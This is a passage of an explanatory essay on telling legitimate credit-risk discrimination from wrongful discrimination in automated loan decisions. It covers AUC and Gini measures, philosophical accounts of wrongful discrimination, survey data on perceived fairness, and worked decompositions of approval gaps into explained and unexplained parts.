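# Telling wanted from unwanted discrimination in automated loan decisions

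## Two meanings of discrimination, and a loan example

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders use the scores to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. The word "discrimination" has two meanings here. Statisticians and bank supervisors use it as praise, since a score discriminates well if it separates people who will repay from people who will not. In morals and law, it is usually an accusation that a lender has held someone's ethnicity, sex or religion against them. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) explains that lenders use screening algorithms to discriminate between good and bad borrowers, but that the same algorithms can also discriminate against people who share a trait such as gender, age or racial origin. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of the training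 data or the model itself.

The two are hard to tell apart because the same model can produce both from the same inputs. If a lender refuses more applicants from one ethnic group than from another, it may have found more bad risks in that group, it may be treating equally good risks from that group worse, or it may be doing both.

### How a lender builds a score

Lenders sorted applicants long before they had computers. In *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, a study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Durand (1941) wrote that a lender tries to distinguish the people likely to repay from the rest, rather than predict an applicant's exact repayment record. That description still holds. Durand gathered about 7,200 past loans from 37 lenders, roughly half of them good and half bad, and compared the two kinds feature by feature.

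One New England bank supplied 100 good loans and 100 bad ones. Of the borrowers with bad loans, 78.0% had spent less than ten years in their current occupation, compared with 54.5% of those with good loans. Durand called this difference of 23.5 points the "efficiency index" of job tenure. An index of 0 would mean that a feature did not separate good loans from bad at all, and an index of 100 would mean that a lender could use it to reject every bad loan without losing a good one. The highest index in the study was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car. Durand also combined several features into rating formulas, which worked better than any single feature. In an appendix to the technical edition, Durand applied "discriminant functions" to the loan samples. These are weighted sums of features, with the weights chosen to separate two groups as much as possible. The approving sense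 of "discrimination" comes from this kind of statistics.

A present-day model follows the same plan with more data. The lender gathers records of past loans with known outcomes, including features of each borrower such as income, debts and payment history. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of features that best predicts repayment in those records. The resulting formula predicts a new applicant's chance of repayment, which is often rescaled into a score. The lender sets a cut-off and approves applicants who score above it. The choice of cut-off is a business decision, because a stricter one avoids defaults but also loses business. Durand noted that a ten-year minimum for job tenure would have excluded more than half of the New England bank's borrowers.

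The records show repayment only for people who received loans, which can hide the importance of a feature that lenders already screen on. Durand found no relation between income and risk in most of the cash-loan samples, and attributed this partly to lenders having already turned away the unemployed and the very poor. Income may matter a great deal among all applicants even if it hardly matters among those approved.

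### Discriminatory power

With any cut-off, some people who would have repaid fall below it and some who will default land above it. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so a count of mistakes at a single cut-off is a poor measure of the score itself. Analysts usually try every cut-off instead, and plot the share of defaulters who fall below each one against the share of repayers who do. The result is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUC, is the standard measure of discriminatory power.

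The area, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a working paper from the international committee of bank supervisors, derives this result. A score with no discriminatory power has an AUC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

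Five old loans are enough to show the calculation. Three borrowers repaid, and their scores were 720, 680 and 610. Two defaulted, with scores of 640 and 560. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a repayer with a defaulter, and in five of them the repayer has the higher score. The exception is the repayer on 610, who ranks below the defaulter on 640. So:

AUC = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Gini coefficient = 2 × AUC − 1 = 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

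The Gini coefficient, which bankers also call the accuracy ratio, rescales the AUC so that a useless score gets 0 and a perfect one still gets 1. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. Under the European Central Bank's rules for banks, *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), a tie counts as half a pair, so if the third repayer had scored 640 instead of 610, the tally would have been 5½ out of 6.

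According to the Basel Committee, Gini coefficients tend to fall between 50% and 80% in practice. The Committee warns that the figure depends heavily on the mix of borrowers, and it sees no way to set a general pass mark. A high figure also does not guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three classes of borrower whose true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The model ranks the classes correctly, but each prediction is only a tenth of the true rate. Supervisors therefore test the accuracy of the predictions, which they call calibration, separately from discriminatory power.

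The more serious limit for telling wanted from unwanted discrimination is that the AUC is calculated only from borrowers' scores and outcomes. Suppose the borrower who repaid despite a score of 610 is the only member of an ethnic minority among the five. The AUC is 0.83, the same as it would be if that borrower belonged to the majority. A lender can therefore report excellent discriminatory power even when the score's errors fall mostly on one group.

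### Discrimination as a moral and legal idea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an entry that surveys the philosophical debate, starts from a generic definition, under which an act discriminates against someone if and only if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. The entry's central example is an employer who dislikes women and fires an employee because she is a woman.

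In lending, the disadvantage may be a refusal, a higher interest rate, a lower credit limit or a demand for more guarantees. It need not leave the person worse off overall. If a bank turns away an applicant who then finds a cheaper loan elsewhere, that bank has still disadvantaged them in the relevant sense.

Disadvantaging someone "because of" a trait can mean two things. On the motivational reading, the trait must be among the decision-maker's reasons. On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to causally explain the disadvantage, whatever anyone's reasons were. The choice of reading matters for credit models because a formula has no motives, and the people who built it may never have thought about the trait.

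Philosophers also disagree about which traits count as grounds for discrimination. If any trait counts, refusing a loan because of low income is discrimination, and so is nearly every refusal a credit model produces. Narrower views count only traits that shape how people deal with one another across many areas of life, such as race and sex, or only traits that mark out disadvantaged groups. A protected attribute is a trait, such as ethnicity, sex or religion, that law or morality wholly or mostly bars as a ground for the decision.

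An act can meet the generic definition of discrimination without being wrong. For example, a railway that sells cheaper tickets to pensioners disadvantages younger passengers because of their age, but few people object. The definition does not explain what makes some discrimination wrong, which could be harm, disrespect or something else.

That openness is useful in lending, where a protected attribute can be a good predictor. Women in Durand's samples were considerably better risks than men. Several credit executives were surprised and suggested that sex might be a proxy for other factors. A lender of the time who added sex to its formula could well have gained discriminatory power. It would also have counted applicants' being male against them, which is discrimination under the generic definition however accurate the prediction. Economists call using group membership as evidence about an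 individual because it predicts the outcome "statistical discrimination". Hurlin and colleagues describe discrimination in credit more narrowly, as worse access or worse terms for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness. Under that wording, the lender could reply that sex *is* related to creditworthiness, and the charge would fail before anyone had asked whether predictive value justifies the treatment, a question the generic definition leaves open.

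Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the indirect kind with an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. Far more women than men lose their jobs as a result. Another employer hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished school. Philosophers often count such rules as indirect discrimination because of their effects alone, and treat justification as a separate matter. The rules fit the generic definition if "because of" is read as explanatory, but not if it is read as motivational.

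Both direct and indirect discrimination can be intended or unintended. A loan officer with an unconscious bias may mark down Black applicants and sincerely deny it, which is direct discrimination without intent. An employer who hates women may choose the height rule in order to exclude them, which is intentional indirect discrimination. Discrimination is direct when the trait leads to disadvantage through someone's representation of the person as a woman or as Black, and indirect when it leads to disadvantage in another way. In a credit model, the nearest equivalent to such a representation is a column of data recording sex or ethnicity. Deleting that column removes the plainest form of direct discrimination, but the remaining columns can still work like the height rule.

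### The loan example

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Group membership is a protected attribute, and each applicant's income is either high or low.

| Group | Income | Applicants | Approval rate | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 700 | 80% | 560 |
| A | Low | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| **A** | **All** | **1,000** | **65%** | **650** |
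| B | High | 400 | 70% | 280 |
| B | Low | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| **B** | **All** | **1,000** | **40%** | **400** |

The approval gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates, is 65 − 40 = 25 percentage points. Group A has more high earners, and a lender has an obvious reason to consider income. But group A applicants are also approved more often than group B applicants with the same level of income. The problem is to work out how much of the 25-point gap is justified and how much is wrong.

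The 25-point gap isn't enough to tell whether a lender decides by income or by group. A second lender with the same applicants could approve 90% of high earners and one in fifteen low earners, whatever their group. It would approve 630 + 20 = 650 people from group A and 360 + 40 = 400 from group B. A third lender could ignore income and approve 65% of group A and 40% of group B at every income level, which also gives 650 and 400. All three lenders would have the same 25-point gap, even though the second decides entirely by income and the third entirely by group.

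A gap of zero would not clear the lender either. Hurlin and colleagues report that equal approval rates, known as statistical parity, are the most commonly used definition of fairness in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* lists the same test as one of many rival measures, and some scholars doubt that any statistical measure captures fairness. Suppose that 90% of group B had high incomes and the lender still approved 70% of the group's high-income applicants and 20% of its low-income applicants. It would approve 630 + 20 = 650 people from group B, exactly as many as from group A. The gap would vanish, but an applicant from group B would still be 10 percentage points less likely to be approved than an applicant from group A with the same level of income.

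The full table is more informative than the single figure, but it records approvals and not repayments, so it can't show how well the model ranks applicants within either group. High earners in group B may have more debt than high earners in group A, or the model may be giving them lower scores for something that is merely correlated with being in group B. Real data leave similar doubts. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a 2026 study of more than 30 million US applications, found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely than White applicants to be denied, even after adjusting for the lender and the applicant's finances.

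If people in group B earn less partly because employers have treated them unfairly, someone has to decide whether the lender may count their lower income against them at all, and more detailed approval rates would not answer that question.

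## Deciding which grounds may count against an applicant

A lender that counts low income against an applicant can point out that low earners default more often. If members of an ethnic group default more often, the lender could say the same about ethnicity, yet most people think it should ignore ethnicity. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of the difference, which would rule out different features. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination but explain algorithmic discrimination less well. The book describes the prospects of a single account as "bleak".

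### Relevance to repayment

On the simplest account, a decision-maker may consider whatever is relevant to a legitimate goal and must ignore everything else. A restaurant that wants to make money has no reason to turn away customers who can pay, so turning them away for being Scorpios would be discrimination. Companies often defend their data in this way. Kiviat (2021) recounts in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* that when the press criticised American Express for setting credit card limits partly by where people shopped, a spokesperson replied that "it's purely math". The head of another company, which lends based on unconventional data, said that "all data is credit data".

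The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination gives counterexamples in both directions to the idea that discrimination means relying on irrelevant grounds. An employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin relies on something irrelevant but does not discriminate. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose business by hiring staff of a certain race, which makes race relevant to profit, but refusing to hire people of that race still seems discriminatory. A lender could rule out the second kind of case by counting only what bears on the applicant's own repayment. A bank with prejudiced depositors could not then cite their prejudice as a reason to refuse group B. But this rule would still allow the lender to count ethnicity whenever it predicts default.

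Counting ethnicity for that reason is statistical discrimination. Economists contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker dislikes dealing with a group and will accept a cost to avoid it. Suppose a lender gains $100 when a borrower repays and loses $900 when one defaults. Two applicants have identical files, except that past records suggest a default risk of 8% for group A and 12% for group B. The expected profits are:

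Group A: 0.92 × $100 − 0.08 × $900 = $20

Group B: 0.88 × $100 − 0.12 × $900 = −$20

A lender that discriminates statistically approves the first applicant and refuses the second. A lender with a distaste for group B would refuse the second applicant even if the risk were 8%, giving up $20 on average each time. On the relevance account, only the lender with the distaste acts wrongly. The restaurant owner with racist customers fits neither description neatly, because the owner may feel no distaste and still profit by catering to the customers' distaste.

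Anti-discrimination law usually also forbids statistical discrimination, and inaccuracy cannot be the whole reason. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points to self-confirming stereotypes. If employers expect members of a group to have fewer skills and reject them for it, members have less reason to acquire skills, and the expectation becomes more accurate. Similarly, if people in group B expected lenders to refuse them and stopped trying to build a credit record, the lenders' prediction could be accurate partly because lenders had acted on it.

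Race is not always an improper ground. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that many people see no injustice when the director of a film about Black lives in Harlem treats applicants differently by race. Race is part of what the role requires, whereas a lender uses it only as evidence about something else, so it is easier to ask the lender to look for other evidence.

A trait may also predict default only by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness gives the example of training data in which every borrower named Jamila happened to default. A model could learn from this data to give the next applicant named Jamila a lower score for no good reason. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every lender uses the same model or data, because Jamila then cannot borrow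 anywhere.

### Being treated as an individual

A reliable payer from group B may complain that the lender has judged the group and not the person. This natural objection to statistical discrimination also applies to the use of income, because many low earners repay their loans. In the loan example, the lender that decides by income alone approves only one low earner in fifteen, and the other fourteen could all make the same complaint. Taken strictly, the objection would forbid all credit scoring.

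The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several philosophical views on judging people by generalisations about their group. Some philosophers would have decision-makers compare each person with a narrower group by using more detail. Eidelson has argued that a decision-maker may use generalisations about race or sex if they also consider how the person has exercised their autonomy. On that view, a lender would have to give weight to what an applicant has actually done with money. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, replies that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences. For example, airports scan everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and many people would think it less fair to scan only the bags of riskier passengers.

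More detail may not help the applicants who most need it. Members of disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict repayment, so the reliable borrowers among them struggle to prove it. According to the encyclopedia, this point comes from the philosopher David Grant, who calls the problem "evidentiary unfairness".

### Choice and control

Another answer is that a lender may hold people's choices against them, but not traits they cannot help, such as ethnicity. A missed payment looks like something the borrower did, so it could count against them.

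This account does not fit religion or age. A bank that refuses Muslims discriminates against them even though people can change their religion. Many people also accept some rules based on age, which nobody can change. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) reports that age was a contentious feature in workshops about fairness in loan decisions. Loan officers pointed out that young people often cannot show a long credit history, and that a lender might think an older applicant too risky if the repayment term is long. Age also differs from ethnicity because everyone who lives long enough passes through the same stages. A rule that disadvantages 20-year-olds can therefore treat people equally over a lifetime, unlike a rule that disadvantages group B.

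A lender that cared whether applicants could control the grounds counted against them would also have to question repayment history. Some people Kiviat surveyed pointed out that medical bills can lower a credit score, a freezing winter can make utility bills unaffordable, and an ex-spouse can delay a childcare payment. A lender can't tell which of these happened from a record of late payment alone.

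### Social salience and group disadvantage

Lippert-Rasmussen limits discrimination to "socially salient" traits, those that matter across many areas of life. This explains why religion belongs with race, even though people can change their religion but not their race. Both have affected hiring, policing, immigration and other areas, while eye colour has not. But an act is not wrong just because it involves a salient trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lippert-Rasmussen's full definition also requires the act to belong to a widespread pattern that makes it harmful or disrespectful, and he treats even an act that meets this definition as only probably wrong, since the definition is a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing.

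The group disadvantage view is narrower than the salience view. They differ on whether a lender discriminates if it refuses members of group A, the better-off majority, because it dislikes that group. This is discrimination on the salience view, since ethnicity is salient whichever group suffers, but not on the group disadvantage view, although the lender may have done something else wrong. Critics of the narrower view think it is obvious that people can discriminate against a majority. Its defenders can answer that the familiar examples of discrimination, such as sexism and racism, nearly always bring disadvantaged groups to mind.

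The group disadvantage view may also count too much as discrimination. Low intelligence is associated with deprivation, but few people call it discrimination when a university selects for intelligence. Income raises the same problem in lending. The poor are disadvantaged by definition, and wealth affects how others treat people in many areas of life, so refusing someone for low income looks like discrimination on either view. In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) see this as a deep tension in most people's views on discrimination. They add that someone can acknowledge the tension without wanting the law to prohibit socioeconomic discrimination.

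### Harm

Harm is an attractive explanation of why discrimination in automated decisions is bad because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A refused mortgage sets an applicant back whether a prejudiced loan officer or a formula made the decision. Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that harm explains what is bad about indirect discrimination by algorithms. Some versions of the account give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off, which would make refusals in group B worse than equally harmful refusals in group A.

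Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Why 'Indirect Discrimination' Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept*, is more sceptical and denies that indirect discrimination is wrong in itself. As the article defines it, indirect discrimination does not reflect an objectionable state of mind, so only disproportionate harm to a group could make it wrong in itself. A lender's rule could still be wrong because of its further consequences.

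The standard objection to the harm account is that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms nobody. Suppose a prejudiced loan officer refuses an applicant from group B and gives a convincing false reason. The applicant finds a cheaper loan the next day and never learns of the prejudice, and the refusal doesn't affect the group's position. Most people would still say that the officer wronged the applicant. Defenders of the harm account can answer that the officer showed bad character but did nothing impermissible. They can also count the loss of that loan as a harm, but then every act of discrimination is wrong by definition, including the harmless-looking ones that people accept. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggests a third reply, that a blanket rule against discrimination does more good than letting people judge each case for themselves. This reply suits lenders because they already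 decide by general rules.

Under the harm account, it is also hard to hold one loan officer responsible for a group's total disadvantage, because that officer's refusals add almost nothing to it. This difficulty is smaller for a model that decides millions of applications.

### Disrespect

Disrespect explains the harmless case more directly. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in 1992 that discrimination is wrong when it rests on a false belief that the victim has less moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen replied by imagining that animals really are our moral equals and that two scientists perform the same painful experiments on them. One scientist believes that animals matter less than people. The other believes that they matter equally, and so has no false belief, but hardly shows them more respect. Eidelson therefore locates disrespect in how people deliberate. On this view, the loan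 officer wrongs the applicant by giving the applicant's interests less weight because of their ethnicity, whatever the officer believes about moral worth.

Some philosophers doubt that a person's state of mind can make an act wrong. T. M. Scanlon argues that it usually affects whether we should blame the person, not whether the act was permissible. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward still does the right thing. Alexander came to think that this objection defeats the disrespect account, while Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception.

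Since a credit model does not deliberate, any disrespect must come from the people who build or use it. The philosopher Sophia Moreau's account of indirect discrimination as negligence is one way to explain how they could show disrespect. Someone can adopt a policy without meaning to disadvantage a group and still fail to give its members' interests enough thought. A lender that never looked at its approval rates for group B could be negligent in this way. Hellman offers another explanation, in which direct discrimination is wrong when it expresses a demeaning message. The message depends on history and convention, so a formula that subtracted points for being Black could demean people even if its designers felt no hostility. Critics reply that a demeaning convention matters only because of the harm it does or the attitude behind it. For example, a tourist who utters a slur without knowing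 what it means, and hurts nobody, seems to have done nothing wrong.

Ordinary people's reactions also depend on whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* proposes that people are less outraged by algorithms because they see them as less motivated by prejudice. That would fit the disrespect account. But lower outrage is weak evidence that automated discrimination is less wrong, because the refused applicant loses the same loan either way.

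### Past injustice and present inequality

*Towards Responsible AI* describes workshops in which a loan officer suggested that nationals might get more approvals than foreigners because nationals usually earn more. This explanation justifies the difference only if the lender is entitled to consider income. Two American legal scholars, Hellman and Eidelson, give different reasons to doubt that it always is.

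Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to compound earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby make its harm worse. A life insurer does this if it charges a woman more because domestic abuse has raised her risk of dying. In Hellman's lending example, Darnell earns less because employers discriminated against his "black-sounding" name. A lender that refuses him for low income extends the effects of that discrimination to housing. Switching to credit history, health and marital status may be no better, since discrimination can have damaged all of these. Better data will not help either, because Darnell does earn less.

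The loan example shows how far this can reach. Suppose group B has 400 high earners, but would have had 700, like group A, if employers had treated its members fairly. The lender that decides by income alone approves 90% of high earners and one in fifteen low earners. Unfair employers have therefore cut the chance of approval from 9/10 to 1/15 for 300 people, which means that the number of lost approvals is:

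300 × (9/10 − 1/15) = 300 × 5/6 = 250

This accounts for the whole difference between the 650 approvals in group A and the 400 in group B. The lender has treated all low earners alike, but on Hellman's account it still has a reason to reconsider.

Other reasons can outweigh that one. Hellman accepts that lenders have good grounds for avoiding defaults, and that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. A lender does not need proof that injustice lowered a particular applicant's income. It should act on the best evidence available, and the reason is weaker if injustice is less likely to be the cause.

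Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Using a history of abuse as a risk factor may seem to treat the abuse as acceptable, but many other criteria would be useful even in a just world. He gives the example of a personality test for prisoners seeking early release. Childhood abuse may have affected a prisoner's result, but the state uses the test only to assess the risk of violence and would give it even if nobody suffered abuse. Repayment history seems similar, since it would presumably help lenders in a just society too. Eidelson also imagines a wealthy, recent African immigrant who has suffered little racial injustice and loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision is troubling even though there is hardly any earlier wrong to compound. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

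Eidelson's own objection concerns future harm. When the worse-off people in a society mostly belong to one race or sex, the pattern itself feeds stereotypes, concentrates disadvantage in isolated neighbourhoods and makes others less sympathetic to those who suffer it. Selecting the best candidates reproduces this pattern, and would do so even if the decision-maker could predict the future perfectly. Real predictions make this worse, because people from disadvantaged groups who would go on to succeed tend to look less promising beforehand.

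The two theories disagree about some applicants. If group B had become poorer without anyone treating it unjustly, Hellman's principle would not apply, although Hellman leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortune. Eidelson's argument would apply just as strongly if the resulting pattern were the same. Now suppose an applicant from the richer group A earns little because an employer cheated them. Hellman's principle covers this applicant, but helping them would not reduce inequality between the groups.

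Eidelson's argument can also favour strict lending. Suppose a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria to approve more Black applicants, and many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. They might end up worse off than if the bank had refused them, and the inequality might grow. In that case Eidelson would prefer the original criteria, despite their larger approval gap.

### Five features compared

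The comparison below shows which of five features a lender might use may count against an applicant under each account. "Suspect" means that using the feature might count as discrimination, though it could still be permissible.

| Account | Income | Ethnicity | Age | Postcode | Repayment history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | Yes, if predictive | Yes, if predictive | Yes, if predictive | Yes |
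| Choice | Only if within the applicant's control | No | No | Only if the applicant could live elsewhere | Only if the missed payments were avoidable |
| Social salience | Suspect, if class is salient | Suspect | Suspect | Not in itself suspect | Not in itself suspect |
| Group disadvantage | Suspect | Suspect for disadvantaged groups only | Depends on the age group | Suspect for poor districts | Not in itself suspect |
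| Harm | Depends on who gains and loses | Usually no | Depends on who gains and loses | No, where refusals deepen local poverty | Usually yes, since a bad loan can hurt the borrower |
| Disrespect | Yes, with equal concern for the applicant | No, if the lender discounts the applicant's interests | Same test as ethnicity | Yes, unless chosen to exclude a group | Yes, with equal concern for the applicant |
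| Compounding injustice | Reason against, if injustice lowered it | Reason against, if injustice explains the link to default | Little reason against | Reason against, if injustice limited where people could live | Reason against, if injustice caused the missed payments |
| Patterned inequality | Reason against, if incomes follow ethnic lines | Reason against | Depends on whether age marks a similar pattern | Reason against, if districts are segregated | Reason against, if records follow ethnic lines |

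Only the relevance account freely allows a lender to use ethnicity when it predicts default. The other accounts imply different objections, which apply to different cases. For example, a lender that used ethnicity only as evidence, with equal concern for everyone, might not show disrespect but could still sustain inequality.

Income is harder to defend as a ground than it first appears. If relevance were the only test, ethnicity could count too, and most of the principles that exclude ethnicity also raise some doubt about income. The accounts disagree even more about postcode, regardless of whether it stands in for ethnicity. Repayment history has the broadest support, but Hellman and Eidelson would each still ask how the record came about or what effect using it will have.

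### What people think is fair

Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults in February 2019 about 16 kinds of data that a lender might use. The survey told them that a statistical analysis had found each kind helpful for predicting late repayment. Respondents rated the fairness of using it from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Some of the average ratings were:

| Information | Average rating |
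|---|---|
| Paying rent on time | 3.97 |
| Credit report or score | 3.82 |
| Income | 3.58 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.89 |
| ZIP code | 2.37 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 |
| Sex | 1.94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 |

The standard errors were all about 0.04, so the gap of 1.72 points between income and race is far too large to be sampling noise. Respondents clearly did not think predictive power was enough, since they believed, or at least had heard, that everything on the list was predictive. Choice does not explain the ratings well either, since people choose their groceries, but information about groceries scored about the same as sex.

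The written answers suggest a stricter idea of relevance. Respondents who called a feature fair usually gave an everyday reason for the link, such as that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Far fewer relied on the statistics. Context also mattered, as 68% thought it fair for lenders to use credit reports or scores, but only 36% thought it fair for car insurers to do so. Few respondents objected to grouping people as such, but those who called a feature unfair often objected that it lumped together morally different people. For example, one person may move house because of an eviction and another to take a better job.

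*I think this is fair* (2025), a smaller qualitative study, examined how people without specialist training judge the fairness of a credit model. Without being prompted, four participants started from whether an applicant could afford the loan and chose features relevant to that, such as the amount of credit, existing credits and the state of the applicant's checking account. They deliberately left out gender. One compared this to testing everyone with the same litmus paper. These four judged the model by its inputs, not by how its decisions turned out for different groups.

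Kiviat also did not tell respondents how using each kind of data would change who got loans, so their ratings cannot show whether they would still consider it fair to use income after learning that it produced a 25-point approval gap. The survey did not ask about age.

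## Splitting an approval gap into explained and unexplained parts

Once a lender has decided that income may count, it can calculate how much of its approval gap is associated with income and how much remains. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) distinguishes "absolute" measures, which treat the whole difference between two groups as discriminatory, from "conditional" measures, which first subtract the part that other characteristics explain. The 25-point gap in the loan example is an absolute measure. To split it, someone has to choose which characteristics count as explanations, and a poor choice makes the split unreliable.

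### The formula

The computer scientists Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) proposed a formula for the explained part in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. It compares the make-up of the two groups while holding approval rates fixed:

Explained gap = sum over all e of [P(e|A) − P(e|B)] × P*(+|e)

Here e is a value of the legitimate feature, such as high income, and P(e|A) and P(e|B) are the shares of each group with that value. P*(+|e) is a common approval rate for everyone with that value, which is the average of the two groups' actual rates. In the loan example, the common rates are:

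High income: (80% + 70%) / 2 = 75%

Low income: (30% + 20%) / 2 = 25%

High earners make up 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and low earners make up 30% and 60%. So:

Explained gap = (0.7 − 0.4) × 0.75 + (0.3 − 0.6) × 0.25 = 0.225 − 0.075 = 15 points

Unexplained gap = 25 − 15 = 10 points

A lender that approved 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners, whatever their group, would approve 600 people from group A and 450 from group B. That lender would still have a 15-point gap, all of it due to the difference in incomes.

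The same calculation separates the other lenders in the example:

| Lender | Approval gap | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lender | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Decides by income alone | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Decides by group alone | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Original approval rates, but 90% of group B have high incomes | 0 | −10 | 10 |

In the last row, group B's higher incomes should have put it 10 points ahead, but less favourable treatment at each income level cancelled that lead. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Žliobaitė and colleagues cite the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into, and within departments there was a small but statistically significant bias in their favour.

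### Why the formula averages the two groups' rates

A fair lender's approval rate can't be observed, so the formula uses an assumed one. Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who scores each applicant objectively, then adds a fixed bonus for one group and subtracts the same amount for the other. If the two groups are equally capable at each value of the legitimate feature, about as many people gain from these adjustments as lose, and the fair rate at each value is midway between the two groups' actual rates.

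The choice of rate makes no difference in the loan example, because group B is 10 points behind at both income levels. It matters when the shortfall varies. Suppose the lender approved 55% of group B's high earners and 30% of its low earners, which again makes 400 approvals and a 25-point gap. The results would then be:

| Common approval rates | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's rates | 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 15 | 10 |
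| Group B's rates | 0.3 × (0.55 − 0.30) = 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 × (0.675 − 0.30) = 11.25 | 13.75 |

The 10 points are how much group B's approval rate would rise if the lender treated its members like those of group A, and the 17.5 points are how much group A's rate would fall if the lender treated its members like those of group B. The second figure is larger because the unequal treatment affects high earners, and group A has more of them. Anyone reporting an unexplained gap should therefore state which rates they used.

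Pooling all applicants and using the overall approval rate at each income level would overstate the explained gap. In the original example, the lender approved 840 of 1,100 high earners (76.4%) and 210 of 900 low earners (23.3%), so pooling would raise the explained gap to 15.9 points. Most high earners belong to group A, so the pooled rate for high earners includes some of that group's favourable treatment, and part of the effect of group membership is counted as an effect of income. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling for this reason. They compare the result to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, because a feature common in the disfavoured group counts against everyone who has it.

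### Equal rates overall, or equal rates at each income

A lender could close its approval gap completely by approving 52.5% of each group. With the incomes in the loan example, one way is to approve 67.5% of high earners and 17.5% of low earners in group A, and 82.5% of high earners and 32.5% of low earners in group B. Applicants from group A would then be 15 percentage points less likely to be approved than applicants from group B with the same income level. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and warn that methods for equalising overall rates will produce it whenever a legitimate feature explains part of the gap. In one of their datasets, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, so a model that assigned both groups the same average income would assign men less than women for the same hours.

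The warning applies only if the feature is legitimate. Someone who thinks past injustice explains group B's lower incomes might see the 15-point advantage as a correction.

The alternative is to require equal rates among people who share the legitimate feature. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this conditional statistical parity. It holds if, for every value e:

P(+|e, A) = P(+|e, B)

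The original lender fails this condition at both income levels, by 10 percentage points each time. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes a measure from legal scholarship, conditional demographic disparity, that tests the same condition by comparing a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals. The two shares are equal exactly when the groups' approval rates are equal. Among high earners in the loan example, group B received 120 of the 260 refusals (46%) but 280 of the 840 approvals (33%).

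An unexplained gap of zero does not guarantee conditional statistical parity. The unexplained gap is a weighted average of the gaps at each income level, and the weights are the average shares of the two groups, here 55% for high earners and 45% for low earners. Suppose a lender favoured group B by 9 points among high earners and group A by 11 points among low earners:

0.55 × (−9) + 0.45 × 11 = −4.95 + 4.95 = 0

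The low earners in group B would have a complaint that the total concealed, so a lender should report the separate gaps as well.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also devised ways of removing only the unexplained part from the data that a model learns from. One, "local massaging", splits past applicants by income, ranks them by how likely they were to succeed, and changes the recorded decisions closest to the borderline. In the loan example, it would turn 50 of group A's approvals into refusals and 50 of group B's refusals into approvals, so that both groups have approval rates of 75% in one income band and 25% in the other. This suits a model that learns from past approvals, but not a credit model that learns from repayment, which has no approvals to relabel. A lender can still apply the formula to its decisions.

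### Adjusting for many features at once

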